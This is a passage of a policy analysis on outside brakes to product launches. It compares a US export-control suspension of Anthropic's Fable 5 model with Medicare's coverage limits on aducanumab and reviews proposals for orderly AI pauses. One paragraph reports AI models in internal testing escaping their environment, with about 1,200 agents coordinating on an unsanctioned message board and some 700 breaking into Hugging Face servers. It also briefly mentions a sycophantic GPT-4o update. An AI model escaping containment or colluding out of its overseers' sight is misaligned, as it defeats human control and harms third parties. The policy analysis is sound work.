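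A longer review might not have helped either. Anthropic says that the US government, British government testers and several private organizations tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that all the testing, including its own, took thousands of hours. Officials still learned of the bypass only after the model was on sale. A power to delay the launch would have prevented the problem only if the delay had lasted until someone found the bypass.

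It's also possible that the government would have acted no matter what Trump had signed. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us," which suggests that officials had already decided the model had to be restricted. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But this administration had also quarreled with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The Pentagon had then labeled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were still in court. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

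The restriction on Fable 5 may also have been a mistake. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view of the risk in an open letter, which is harder to dismiss than the company's own statement. The new filter doesn't show that the restriction was justified, because a company whose main product is offline will fix almost anything a regulator complains about. Since the government hasn't published its evidence, outsiders can't check whether it had a better reason than the one Anthropic describes.

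The most plausible account is that officials would probably have tried to stop Fable 5 with or without the disclaimer, and did it badly because Congress had given them no suitable procedure. If so, the disclaimer matters mainly as a symptom of the same reluctance to regulate that left the country without a law on pausing models.

### Medicare and aducanumab

Most Americans with Alzheimer's disease are over 65 and have Medicare, so Medicare's decision on whether to pay for aducanumab mattered almost as much as the FDA's approval. Biogen had set a price of $56,000 a year. On July 12, 2021, five weeks after the approval, Medicare's administrators opened a formal review. They published a proposal on January 11, 2022, took comments for 30 days and announced their final decision on April 7. For drugs of this type with only accelerated approval, Medicare would pay only for patients in randomized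 trials that the FDA had allowed or the National Institutes of Health supported. If such a drug later received ordinary approval, Medicare would pay for it more widely, provided doctors collected data on their patients.

Caution did return by another route here, because Medicare made payment depend on the proof of benefit that the FDA had postponed. By law, Medicare decides whether a treatment is "reasonable and necessary" for its patients, which is a different question from whether a company may sell it.

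But the FDA could have refused aducanumab, so outsiders can slow deployment even when the reviewer has the power to say no. This can happen when people with some other power distrust the reviewer's decision.

The effect on use was large, though Medicare wasn't solely responsible. Biogen sold about $3 million of the drug in 2021, enough at the original price to treat roughly 50 people for a year. Several major hospitals had already refused to give it, and some private insurers had refused to pay for it. Biogen halved the price in January 2022 and still found few buyers. After Medicare's final decision, it dismantled most of its sales operation, and in January 2024 it announced that it was abandoning the drug and ending the confirmatory trial. The collapse of the market therefore also removed the best chance of finding out whether the drug worked.

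Medicare also applied its rule to the whole class of drugs that remove amyloid from the brain, though it had written the rule in response to one drug with poor evidence. A second drug in the class, lecanemab, received accelerated approval in January 2023, after a large trial had shown that it slowed patients' decline by 27 percent. Medicare kept the tight restriction on it until the FDA granted ordinary approval that July, so most patients who wanted it had to wait six months despite the fairly good evidence for it.

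### Notice, reasons and appeal

The prediction that outside intervention will come with less notice fits the AI cases but not the drug case.

| | Aducanumab | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nine months from opening the review to the decision | About 90 minutes | Before launch |
| Public standard | Yes, though loosely worded | None for suspending a model | None |
| Reasons | Published at length | None in the letter | Cybersecurity, without published findings |
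| Way to object | Public comments, then a formal challenge | Private negotiation | Private negotiation |
| Length | Until ordinary approval | 19 days | About two weeks |

Medicare was slower and more open because Congress required it to be. The law on coverage decisions sets deadlines, requires a comment period and lets patients challenge the result. The export-control statute exempts most decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. When an outside agency slows deployment, it therefore follows its own rules, which may have nothing to do with the product.

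The need for speed can justify some of the difference. A payer can spend nine months assessing a drug whose benefits are doubtful, but officials who think criminals are about to use an AI model can't wait that long. This explains the short notice better than the silence afterward, since nineteen days was long enough to publish a summary of the evidence.

Commerce's choice of tool also made the restriction less well targeted. The reported fault was in Fable 5's protection against misuse for hacking, but the order restricted access by nationality. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using the model while shutting out a German hospital. It also kept Anthropic's foreign staff away from a model the company was trying to repair. A narrower order might have restricted the cyber functions for everyone and left the rest of the model available.

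Nobody can count on outsiders to slow a release. Doctors could prescribe the lung cancer drug Zepzelca for six years before the FDA withdrew it, and OpenAI, not an outside body, withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Aducanumab and Fable 5 are well known because somebody intervened. So to learn how often caution returns, a researcher would have to start with a list of questionable releases and count how many someone outside the review tried to stop.

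### What reviewers ask once a brake exists

Even unpredictable government suspensions can make a company's own reviewers more careful. In the earlier example, holding a flagged product cost the developer 4, so it would do so only if it expected to bear more than about 22 percent of the harm from release. Now suppose that the government suspends a third of defective products after release and that each suspension costs the developer 20. About 30 percent of flagged products are defective, so releasing one adds an expected loss of about 2. The threshold for holding the product then falls to about 11 percent of the harm, ignoring any harm that suspension prevents.

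That works only if the government can tell defective products from sound ones. If it suspended repaired products just as often, holding a product back to fix it wouldn't lower the risk of a suspension, and the figure would go back to 22 percent. A developer that thinks officials act mainly on politics has a new reason to spend more on its relationship with them, but not on testing. The secrecy about Fable 5 is also harmful because other companies can't learn from the case what to test.

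Companies will probably look harder at the risks they can see officials care about. In 2026 that risk was cybersecurity. Anthropic's new commitments all concern security, and OpenAI showed the government its models' capabilities before launching GPT-5.6. A tester who doubts a cyber safeguard is now in a stronger position because she can tell her superiors that Commerce might pull the model, but a tester worried about flattery or bad medical advice can't make that argument.

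A measure that slows releases doesn't cover models still inside the company. In July, AI models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy, about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. Outside researchers don't know whether the government's framework tests for such behavior.

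The power to slow deployment may also discourage people from sharing bad news. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop volunteering information if the government can use it to restrict their models, and it recommends that the threshold for a review not depend on what they volunteer. Researchers who find a way to bypass a model's safeguards may also hesitate to report it if doing so could take the model away from hundreds of millions of people when a quiet repair would have been enough.

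### Proposals for an orderly pause

Many critics of the suspension want the government to be able to pause models under set rules. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress.

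De Mooy proposes that officials publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review while keeping the tests themselves secret. Encryption offers a precedent, since export rules have long stated the relevant key lengths openly. A simple number is harder to choose for AI. Earlier proposals based the threshold on the computing power used to train a model, but developers can stay just below it, or improve a model afterward with little extra computing. De Mooy would therefore use any published number only as a first screen.

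De Mooy would also set a maximum length for each review and let the company release the model when time ran out, unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave reasons. This deadline is stricter than the FDA's, because the model would be approved by default if officials didn't act. It would protect companies from endless delay, but it would also put the burden of proof on reviewers just when they may have found a fault they can't yet explain. Her list of possible outcomes does include a short delay to gather more evidence, which would help if the rules made that delay easy enough to get.

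The Atlantic Council concentrates on emergencies. It proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a widely used model, and send the finding to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Neither the time limit nor an appeal that took a month to hear would have shortened the Fable 5 suspension, which lasted 19 days. The written finding would have made more difference, because Congress would have seen the government's evidence by the following week.

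The Atlantic Council also wants to reduce the role of the National Security Agency, which sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes the same. The federation would have independent federally funded research centers check the assessments. The Atlantic Council would give the lead to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing team for testing AI models, and let Commerce restrict a model only after CAISI issues a written finding.

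CAISI isn't ready for that job. It is short of money and has no confirmed director. *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026) also cites reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Commerce could publish criteria for a pause within weeks, but building a team that could apply them well and publish its findings would take longer.
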